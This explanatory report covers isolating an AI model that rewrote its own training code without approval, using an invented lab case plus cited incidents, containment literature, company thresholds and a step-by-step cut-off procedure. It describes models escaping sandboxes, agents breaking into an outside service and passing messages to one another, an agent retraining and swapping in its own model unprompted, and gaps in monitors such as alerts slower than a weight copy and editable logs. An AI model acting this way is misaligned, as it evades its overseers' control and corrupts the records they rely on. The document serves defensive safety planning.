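# Isolating a powerful AI in a sealed facility after signs of uncontrolled self-improvement

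## What does it mean to isolate an AI that has begun to improve itself?

Isolating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means removing its ability to communicate with anything outside a defined boundary. A developer might consider this when a system that helps build its own successor starts doing so in ways nobody approved. An AI system improves itself when it makes itself or its successor more capable by changing the weights (the numbers that make up the model), the training code or the software around the model. Developers authorize much of this work. Self-improvement is uncontrolled when the developers did not authorize it, cannot explain it or cannot reliably stop it.

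The worked examples below all use one invented case. A laboratory has a research model that only its staff use, while an older version serves customers. The research model has one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and runs as 5,000 copies in two data centers. Engineers find that the model changed its own training code without approval, and that the next version scored far above the laboratory's forecast. Nobody yet knows how much of the gain came from the change.

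Parts of this running case have real counterparts. AI systems already do a large share of the authorized work. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (July 2026) cites a disclosure by the developer Anthropic that its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code. The closest parallel to the unauthorized change is in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026), from the security company Irregular. It describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent was given a routine software-maintenance task. The agent retrained the model behind the application and replaced the old version with the new one, without being told to do either. The agent itself ran on that model, so its future copies would run on the altered weights. Irregular also showed that this kind of training can remove refusals the model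 had learned, which matters for safety even if the model becomes no more capable.

### What the system physically is

The model is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as typical entries, and even a specialist would struggle to tell from such numbers what the model was for. The model in the running case has a trillion of them at one byte each, so the file is one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. A link that carries ten gigabits a second would copy it in about 13 minutes (eight trillion bits divided by ten billion a second is 800 seconds).

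The hardware consists mainly of accelerators, chips that carry out many multiplications at once. Suppose each accelerator in the running case has 200 gigabytes of memory. The one-terabyte file of weights fills five of them, and a running model also needs room for the material it is working on, so allow eight. Each running copy is called an instance, and 5,000 instances occupy 40,000 accelerators. That many chips fill buildings and draw metered power, whereas copies of the weights are easy to make and hard to count. But a stolen or stray copy could start running on only eight accelerators.

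An instance can affect the rest of the world only through what the laboratory has connected to it. Credentials are the passwords, keys and permissions that other computers accept from it. In the running case, some credential must have allowed it to edit the training code. Network links join the accelerators to one another, the two data centers to each other, and both data centers to the staff's computers and the internet. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that such links are needed so that customers can send requests to the machines that hold the weights, and so that researchers can put weights on research machines to train new models. According to OpenAI, nearly all the benefit of a model comes from being online.

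So "moving the AI" is imprecise. Engineers copy the file to accelerators at the new site, start instances there and stop the old ones. The original file stays where it was until someone erases it. The running example also involves at least three sets of weights (the older version customers use, the research model and its unexpectedly strong successor), plus the altered training code, which is separate from all three.

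### From sandbox to sealed facility

Isolation comes in degrees, and the mildest is the sandbox, a software environment meant to confine a program. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016), an early survey of how to test a possibly dangerous artificial general intelligence (AGI), describes two ways to build one. The operating system can block a program from everything except a list of permitted files and resources, or a virtual machine can give the program its own operating system inside the real one. In both cases the hardware may still be connected to a network, so the confinement depends on the software that enforces it. Models escaped from sandboxes in 2026, but sandboxes remain the normal arrangement, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company uses them to contain models during research.

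In a network cut-off, engineers block traffic between the machines and the outside, whatever the program on them does. OpenAI adopted a version of this in October 2026, after incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems, which is different from self-improvement. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an "offline world", and EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* quotes the company on drawing "a strict security boundary around the resources the agent is authorized to use". The models work with a stored version of the web. But according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. A laboratory can therefore truthfully say that a model has no internet access even though its facility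 still has some connections to the outside.

An air-gapped system has no cable or wireless link to the outside. In the running case, the laboratory's two data centers could no longer exchange data, so it would have to maintain two separate isolated systems or give one up. Air-gapped AI already exists for privacy reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that Northrop Grumman, the aerospace company, runs openly available models on its own air-gapped servers rather than trust outside developers with its data. But Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not protect the test records or the test hardware from the system inside. If the research model can write to its own logs, an air gap will not make those logs trustworthy, and the engineers need them to find out what happened.

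The strictest degree of isolation is a sealed facility, a guarded site with air-gapped computers where people, equipment and data pass only through inspected points. The nearest published design is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which proposes purpose-built sites that divide their systems into strict partitions and pass data through diodes, devices that only let it flow one way. RAND's aim is to stop hostile states from stealing or tampering with a model, not to contain a model that its own developer distrusts. Both aims call for walls, guards and one-way links, but containment also has to deal with an opponent already inside. RAND's design would help limit self-improvement because its sites are only for inference, meaning the running of a finished model, and their software is fixed, so a model there should have no training code to rewrite.

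Isolation does not, on its own, stop self-improvement. If the sealed facility contains the weights, the training code and thousands of accelerators, it contains everything the process needs. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a small, authorized demonstration by researchers at six American universities. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, practice problems in mathematics and a programming workspace, but no internet access or working training tools. The model edited some of its weights, and its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The work covers one family of models and nobody appears to have replicated it, so it is weak evidence about anything larger, but it does show that self-improvement does not, in principle, require a network.

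Babcock and colleagues grade containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light measures take about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably slow the work or the system, and heavy ones severely hinder either. A basic sandbox would count as light and a sealed facility as heavy. Babcock and colleagues judged in 2016 that light containment would probably not be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

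### Four different decisions

Deciding how tightly to isolate a model is separate from deciding whether to run it at all, and talk of "shutting it off" tends to blur the two. The laboratory has four options.

| Decision | Instances of the research model | Its weights | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | All 5,000 may run, with fewer permissions | Kept | Restore the permissions |
| Isolate and keep running | Some or all run behind a boundary | Kept inside the boundary | Reopen the links |
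| Stop and keep the weights | None run | Kept in storage | Load the file and restart |
| Stop and delete the weights | None run | Every copy erased | None, short of training again |

Restricting might only mean withdrawing the credential that gives access to the training code. A developer can also switch from one course to another within days. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that, right after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, it paused the research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited path for running code and reviewed the remaining work case by case. In the table's terms, it stopped some runs, kept the weights, and later let work resume under restriction.

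The last two rows both count as shutdown, but in one the laboratory keeps the weights and in the other it deletes them. If it keeps them, it can study them and restart the model, but so can anyone who steals the file. If it deletes them, it loses the best evidence of why the successor scored so well, and it must make sure it has found every backup. Unless the laboratory also removes the altered training code, a new training run with that code might produce a similar model.

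The laboratory has to decide separately what to do with each set of weights. It could isolate the research model, stop the successor but keep its file, and leave the older version serving customers. Pausing training is a different measure, since it halts work on the next version but may leave all 5,000 instances of the current one running.

### Good's explosion and Bostrom's box

The fear of uncontrolled self-improvement predates the AI systems it now concerns. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the mathematician I. J. Good (1966), begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage that Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* dates to 1965, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines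 is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The weak point in the argument is the repetition, because a machine that can design a better one may improve on itself only slightly, and the gains may not hold up from round to round. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some score and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total never passes 20 points. If each round instead adds one and a half times as much as the last, the gains run 10, 15, 22.5, and the fifth round alone adds about 50. The running case has only one surprising round, which fits both patterns. Published experiments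 so far provide little evidence about whether gains continue. In the university preprint, every session started again from the original weights, so the gains could not build on one another. Hindustan Times describes work by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a small language model by adjusting its weights, multiplying its score on a mathematics test by six. However, the models Astra worked on were thousands of times smaller than Astra.

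Good left open how anyone would keep control if the machine were not docile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up that problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, treating isolation as one tool among several. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, separates capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. "Boxing" is a type of capability control that keeps the AI's interaction with the outside world to a minimum. Capability control also includes incentives to cooperate, "stunting", which limits the system's abilities or information, and "tripwires", tests that shut the system down if it crosses some limit. An essay on the book from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) describes one form of boxing, physical boxing, as placing the AI in a container and letting it act only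 through a chosen set of devices.

These categories fit the running case quite well. Cutting the network links is boxing, taking away the training code is stunting, and an alarm that halts every instance when one of them touches the weights is a tripwire. A laboratory that only cut the network links would limit the model's reach but not its means of improving itself. Bostrom also saw a difficulty in boxing itself, since an AI must interact with the world to be useful and small interactions are hard to eliminate. Bloom and Multicore's definition in *AI Boxing (Containment)* allows the boxed system limited communication with a human liaison. Whether such a box can contain an AI is disputed. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, thinks long-term confinement is unlikely and hopes mainly to gain time.

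A brief search of news coverage up to November 2026 found no public case of a developer moving a model to a sealed site because it had improved itself, though a company might do so without announcing it. Some security experts have proposed similar isolation for another reason. They told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, that air-gapped environments may become essential for testing the models most skilled at hacking. In remarks to Fortune reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that disconnecting data centers from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He questioned whether the gain in safety would justify that burden for a company acting alone.

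## Which signs of self-improvement would justify isolation?

Many AI systems now speed up their developers' research, and that alone is a poor reason to isolate one. The case for isolation begins when a system changes itself without approval, and it is stronger if the developers cannot explain the result or are no longer sure they could stop the process. People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for all of this. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the definitions. Some writers apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's abilities to its own improvement, some only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and some only to improvement with no human involvement. A laboratory with a rule to "isolate on recursive self-improvement" would have to act today under the loosest definition and might act too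 late under the strictest.

### What would reveal each kind

In assisted research, people choose the questions and the AI helps them finish sooner. The best evidence of a speedup is a comparison of the same kind of work done with and without the AI. Counting output is easier but less informative, because more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes figures showing that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also cites an influential 2025 study in which AI made experienced programmers less productive.

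In supervised improvement, the AI does much of the work on its successor while people approve the steps. A laboratory can track this through the share of research tasks the AI leads, how often its research decisions are better than those of staff, and the time between model generations. In the most extreme case, the AI designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of this stage, "We are not there yet", and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a similar statement from OpenAI. Self-improvement can be fast even when people are involved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a mathematical study, notes that an AI development system can run largely on its own output while many people still take part, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently.

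Engineers can detect unapproved self-modification by comparing what is on the machines with what people approved. They can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and training code, check it against the approved version's fingerprint, and match every training job to a person who requested it. These checks catch a change whether or not it improved the model. They would have caught the agent that replaced its own model during routine maintenance in Irregular's experiments. But they work only if the system cannot alter the records.

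Developers can also monitor what a model does and writes as it works. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes monitors that sample every token (a fragment of text) and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add roughly 20% to the computing bill, which in the running case means another 8,000 accelerators on top of 40,000. The laboratory's fastest outside link could carry a full copy of the weights in about 13 minutes, so an alert that met the 30-minute target could still come too late.

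OpenAI was not running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model. A laboratory that monitors only the models it thinks will be powerful will miss one that turns out stronger than expected, like the successor in the running case. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists two related limits on its assessment: models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

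To test whether the unapproved edit in the running case caused the jump in scores, the engineers could train two models that differ only in the edited code. Using small models would take less compute, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in training methods have brought larger gains at large scale, about 2.5 times a year at the frontier compared with 1.5 times for small models. A test on small models could therefore understate the edit's effect.

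### When each gain brings the next one sooner

Even approved self-improvement could become too fast for developers to keep up with if each gain made the next arrive sooner. A simple model shows when that would happen. Let A be the system's capability and R the total research effort so far. Suppose that A = R^r, where r measures how strongly capability rises with effort, and that the AI does the research, so R grows at rate A.

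Doubling A requires multiplying R by 2^(1/r), because that factor raised to the power r is 2. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But the AI works twice as fast as it did at the same point in the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r - 1) times as long as the last. That ratio is about 0.89 when r is 1.2 and about 1.19 when r is 0.8.

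If the first doubling takes six months, the later ones run as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 28.5 months | About 12 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | About 3 years |

Cunningham and colleagues use a more general form of the same idea. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if the growth rate rises as the technology improves, with outside inputs such as human labor and computing power held fixed. This means a 1% better technology must raise the speed of improvement by more than 1%. In the simple model, that speed is r times A^(2 - 1/r). The exponent is above 1 only when r is above 1, so both versions have the same threshold, r = 1.

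When r is 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than 55 months, so the model predicts infinite capability in under five years. That is impossible, so at least one of its assumptions must fail before then. The model treats capability as a single number, keeps r constant and leaves out human researchers. It also assumes that every improvement takes effect at once, whereas *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes a delay before an improvement speeds up research. If each successor in the running case took two months to train, the tenth doubling at r = 1.2 would take little longer than the training itself.

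The most important assumption is fixed computing power. This assumption may understate the feedback in the open economy, where revenue from a better model can be used to buy more accelerators. But research also needs computing power for experiments, so a fixed supply could limit progress however clever the AI becomes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labor can replace experimental computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A sealed facility fits the assumption better than an ordinary laboratory does, because a system inside cannot rent or buy more machines.

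A jump in scores may also be a one-off. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and the AI cuts one of them to almost nothing. Training then takes about half as much computing power, and the AI can gain little more until it improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

Further rounds would show whether the jump in the running case was a growth spurt or the start of an acceleration. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) calls research by AI agents self-sustaining if, without human input, each generation improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. That test requires at least two rounds, and each round produces a stronger model. A laboratory that waited for proof of acceleration before isolating anything would have to let the process it fears continue. An unapproved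 edit is a better trigger because engineers can confirm it after the first round.

### What the measurements show

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how strong the feedback is now by multiplying three numbers, whose product must exceed 1. The first, the return to research, is about 1, since research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. The second, the response of capability to more efficient methods, is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to that score. The third and least certain number is how much research effort rises with each extra point. It would have to be at least 15%, because 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

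Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point over 16 points. Multiplying this by the other two numbers gives a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be strengthening.

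The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. The two METR researchers who helped write the paper say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

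Other measurements describe how much research AI already does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. The figure also appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter essay on the company's record. OpenAI estimates that its agents do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

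| Who measured | What they measured | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research that Claude leads, under human supervision | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Anthropic | How often its model's research decisions beat those of human researchers | 64% in April 2026, 50% for models from 2025 | Covers decisions, not whole projects |
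| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their own speed-up | About 4 times | Self-reported |
| METR | Technical workers' estimates of their own speed-up | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reported |
| OpenAI | Work by agents compared with work by human researchers | Three days to one | A day of agent work may be worth less |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Extra research effort per index point | About 9%, with 15% needed | Relies on Anthropic's staff survey |

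Developers produced most of these figures, and the independent estimate of feedback depends on one of them. None of the figures would show whether a model had made an unapproved edit. A model that leads only 1% of the research could still alter its own training code, and Claude's share of research could reach 90% with every step authorized.

In September Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, but it changed its position two months later. In a stock-market filing of November 10, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what current models have done. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold,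 though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

### What the company thresholds require

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, but the company leaves its response fairly open. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the company must now consider further measures, including wider monitoring of its models, stronger computer infrastructure and more intensive testing. The article also notes that there is no evidence Anthropic has a system capable of autonomous self-improvement.

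Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, removed a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, who describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic can still choose to slow down. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training for its next models from November 2026 to January 2027, which chief executive Dario Amodei called precautionary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also preparing policy proposals on the speed of research.

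The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

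*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that the framework never defines safeguards good enough for the Critical level. It also notes that OpenAI named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks when it released GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. An independent check on self-improvement would matter a great deal, because a finding of Critical could force the company to stop its most valuable work.

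OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after the Hugging Face breach and evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. By November, it required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the company has also proposed shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement and oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review.

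Google DeepMind also uses two thresholds in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. One covers AI that substantially accelerates AI development, and the other covers AI that can fully automate a research team's work. The company's main response is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run in a stated setting. It reviews that case before external release and before large-scale internal use.

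| Company | Self-improvement threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of capability progress | Consider more monitoring, stronger infrastructure and more testing |
| OpenAI, High | Like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | Safeguards during development, and a halt until the company has specified them |
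| Google DeepMind | AI substantially accelerates AI development, or automates a research team | Safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

These thresholds concern how capable a model is or how fast research moves. A fairly weak model that rewrote its own training code without permission might cross none of them, and crossing one does not automatically lead to isolation. The laboratory in the running case would therefore also need a rule for unapproved changes, and a sensible one would treat any confirmed unapproved change to the weights or training code as grounds for temporary restriction, whatever the model's scores. The laboratory would have grounds for full isolation if it also could not explain a jump in capability or could not show that it could stop every instance.

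### Grading the warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to detect approaching threats. An indicator is a type of behavior that would suggest a coming loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that the behavior has occurred. For example, a model altering its own training is an indicator, while a log entry of the alteration is an indication. The distinction helps a laboratory decide in advance what to look for.

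The think tank, known as IST, proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend
- manipulating people
- deception
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- drifting away from its intended behavior over time

IST places systems that modify their own design or training procedures under "drift". It reports that researchers have documented all seven in some form, but says there is no hard evidence yet that an actual loss of control could happen.

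IST then grades the overall situation from 0 to 5. At Level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. Level 1 covers indications seen only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 begins with isolated incidents in real use, or with several research findings that point to the same indicator. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Level 4 signs include widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, and three or more indicators in a single case. At Level 5, the means of control have broken down and corrections no longer work.

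The running case is hard to place on this scale. Only staff use the research model, so read literally, the scale puts it at Level 1. But if the model used a permission it should not have had and then hid the edit, the case would involve unauthorized acquisition, deception and drift, and three indicators together are a sign of Level 4. The laboratory might change its assessment from Level 1 to Level 4 after a day of reading logs.

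The scale also depends heavily on how widely a behavior has spread, which suits products with many users better than a research model inside one company. A serious problem could remain at Level 1 because nobody outside the laboratory had access to the model. Decisions about isolation would be safer if they gave more weight to concealment and resistance to shutdown than to the number of incidents. A model that hides its changes makes the engineers' records unreliable, and one that resists shutdown may not leave them time to collect more.

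### Why most alarms may be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 checks for uncontrolled self-improvement, and it is under way in 1% of them. The detector catches 90% of the 100 real cases and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 9,900. That makes 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the 585 alarms are real.

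These figures are invented, and the answer depends mostly on the first, the share of checks that involve a real case. If that share is only 0.1%, the chance that an alarm is genuine falls to about 2%. If it is 10%, the chance rises to 67%. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often uncontrolled self-improvement happens, so a laboratory should be suspicious of any exact probability attached to an alarm. In the running case, the starting probability should be well above 1%, because the engineers have already confirmed an unapproved edit. If it were 30%, an alarm from the same detector would raise it to about 89%.

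A second, different test with the same accuracy would help a great deal. In the 1% case, a second alarm raises the chance that the problem is real from 15% to 77%. This holds only if the two tests do not make the same mistakes. If both read logs that the model can edit, they may fail together, and the second result adds little. Comparing the weights with a fingerprint stored on a separate system would be a better check.

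Meanwhile, the laboratory has to respond, and since the alarm has only a 15% chance of being correct, a response it can undo is better. It could withdraw the model's access to the training code, stop the successor from running, and keep every file for investigation. If it deleted the model after every alarm, it would destroy a harmless one 495 times out of 585. Temporary isolation is also reversible, though more burdensome than withdrawing a permission.

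With the same numbers, the laboratory responds 6.5 times for every real case, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the harm prevented in each real case is more than 6.5 times the cost of one first response. If a day of restricted work costs $2 million, each real case would have to cause more than $13 million in damage, assuming that the restriction prevents all of it. A stolen copy of a frontier model could easily do more damage than that.

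The laboratory may be unable to undo the harm even if it can reverse its response. If the model might send out its own weights, engineers should cut the relevant links at once and run the second test afterwards. They should also decide beforehand who will review the restriction and when. With more than five false alarms for every real one, staff will soon be tempted to ignore the detector or switch it off.

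## How is a running AI cut off from outside communication?

Once the laboratory in the running case decides to isolate its research model, engineers have to cut 5,000 active instances off from the outside world without destroying the records that could explain the unapproved edit. They would stop new jobs, block outbound traffic, revoke the model's credentials, freeze the instances, save logs and memory, and then account for every copy of the weights.

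Cutting off a running AI resembles the normal response to a computer break-in. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on 2012 guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. That guidance moves from preparation and detection to containment, removal of the threat, recovery and a later review. In Gruetzemacher's framework, containment only halts the incident, and the AI may survive it. If anyone relaxes the restrictions before the threat is removed, the situation returns to where it was before containment.

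### The cut-off, step by step

Engineers first set the scheduler, the program that assigns work to accelerators, to reject new jobs. Otherwise the scheduler could keep starting instances with new credentials while engineers stopped the old ones. They have to block training jobs too, because one of them might be using the altered code to produce another successor.

They then block outbound traffic at the routers and firewalls that connect the cluster to other networks, because changing a few devices is quicker than changing settings on thousands of machines. The new rule should refuse everything by default and close connections that are already open, because some firewalls check only new ones. It should also cover the link between the two data centers, or a gap at one site would expose both. If the older model that serves customers shares this network, the laboratory has to move it, take it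 offline or leave open a path that the research model might use.

If engineers suspect that weights are already being copied out, they should block traffic first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause a flagged activity. In the running case, the weights would be gone before then. The laboratory could therefore automate the first two steps, which are easy to reverse, and leave the others to people. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidents and a planned escalation by people against an AI that resists control, but on the first day the laboratory would not know which kind of incident it had.

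A firewall rule may also be added too late to contain the AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls firewalls essential but possibly insufficient, and warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

Engineers revoke credentials next. A copied password can work from anywhere on the internet, and the model could still use its own credentials inside the boundary to change code or delete records. Some credentials remain valid for minutes or hours after an administrator cancels them, which is one reason to block traffic first. Engineers must keep the accounts that collect logs active, and should issue themselves new credentials from machines the model has never had access to.

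The engineers can then halt the instances or freeze them. Halting ends each program and releases its memory. Freezing suspends each program and leaves its memory intact while the power stays on, so it is better for an investigation if the engineers trust the freeze to hold.

Saving that memory would take about 22 hours at 100 gigabytes a second, because the 40,000 accelerators hold 8 petabytes between them (40,000 times 200 gigabytes). But 5 petabytes of it should be 5,000 identical copies of the one-terabyte weights, so engineers can check each copy's fingerprint and save only those that differ. The other 3 petabytes, which include the material each instance was working on, would take a little over eight hours. Engineers save memory first because it disappears when the power fails. They can then save the machines' own disks and the central logs, and leave backups until last.

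Finally, the laboratory looks for every copy of the weights. Copies may exist in storage, backups, the second data center and researchers' own machines, and training usually saves many intermediate versions. Searching by file fingerprint finds only exact copies, because changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. Engineers therefore also need to look for any file of a suspicious size, and to compare the traffic that left the cluster with the size of the weights to see whether a copy could have been sent out. They can then secure the copies they find. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) deactivated the internal model involved, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

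If the count suggests that a copy has left, responders would need to find the machine running it, because blocking traffic at the laboratory would not stop a copy already running elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls for ways to identify the hardware that runs a rogue AI, and warns that shutdown becomes much harder once the system has spread to personal computers and other machines outside data centers.

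### What the laboratory loses if it wipes evidence first

If an engineer finds unapproved training code and immediately overwrites it with the approved version, the laboratory may lose the edit and the record of when it was made and from which account. Without the edit, the laboratory could no longer test whether the change caused the jump in scores. Restarting the instances would also erase their working memory, which might show what task the model was doing when it made the change.

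OpenAI faced a related problem in July 2026, when agents gained control of an internal service through unauthorized access rather than self-improvement. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that on July 5 engineers took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that rebuilding the service cleared messages the agents had been leaving for one another. The leaders of the response did not yet understand how important those messages were. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. A preserved copy is therefore useful only if someone studies it before work restarts.

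Keeping the evidence is risky because, in the running case, it includes the successor's weights and the code that produced them. The laboratory should encrypt both and store them on machines with no accelerators. Investigators who need to run the successor can ask for a copy inside the boundary.

### What the cluster needs from outside

Blocking all traffic also breaks connections that the cluster needs for ordinary work. MPost's *OpenAI Unveils Research Infrastructure Architecture For Secure Training Of Advanced AI Models* (2024) reports that OpenAI's research clusters used a Microsoft identity service to check logins, along with services that guard secret keys and control changes to the infrastructure's code. If the laboratory in the running case relied on an outside identity service, blocking traffic could lock out its own engineers unless it had already set up emergency accounts inside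 the cluster. Many people may depend on these connections. InfoCom cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who described thousands of researchers building, changing and testing training environments.

| Connection | Ordinary use | Replacement after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | Machines fetch packages and security fixes | Staff inspect updates elsewhere and send them in by a one-way link |
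| Logging and measurements | Machines report activity and faults to a central service | A one-way link carries records out to storage that nobody can overwrite |
| Authentication | An identity service checks who is logging in | A small identity server inside the boundary, with new accounts |
| Remote administration | Engineers control machines from their offices | Consoles on site, on a separate management network |
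| Staff access | Researchers start experiments and read results from their own computers | A small team uses terminals on site |
| Physical media | Technicians bring in laptops and drives | Approved drives enter through one inspection point and do not leave |
| Clocks | Machines take the time from outside servers | A clock on site, so that engineers can put log entries in order |
| Web pages | Models look up information | Stored copies of selected pages |

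Any connection exempted from the block may be a weakness and should be treated with suspicion. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept some connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's test agents then found weaknesses in almost all of those services. OpenAI has since fixed flaws and tightened its network restrictions. Losing access to live web pages may be less of a problem. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that, according to the company, training and most evaluation do not need them.

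### One-way links and separate controls

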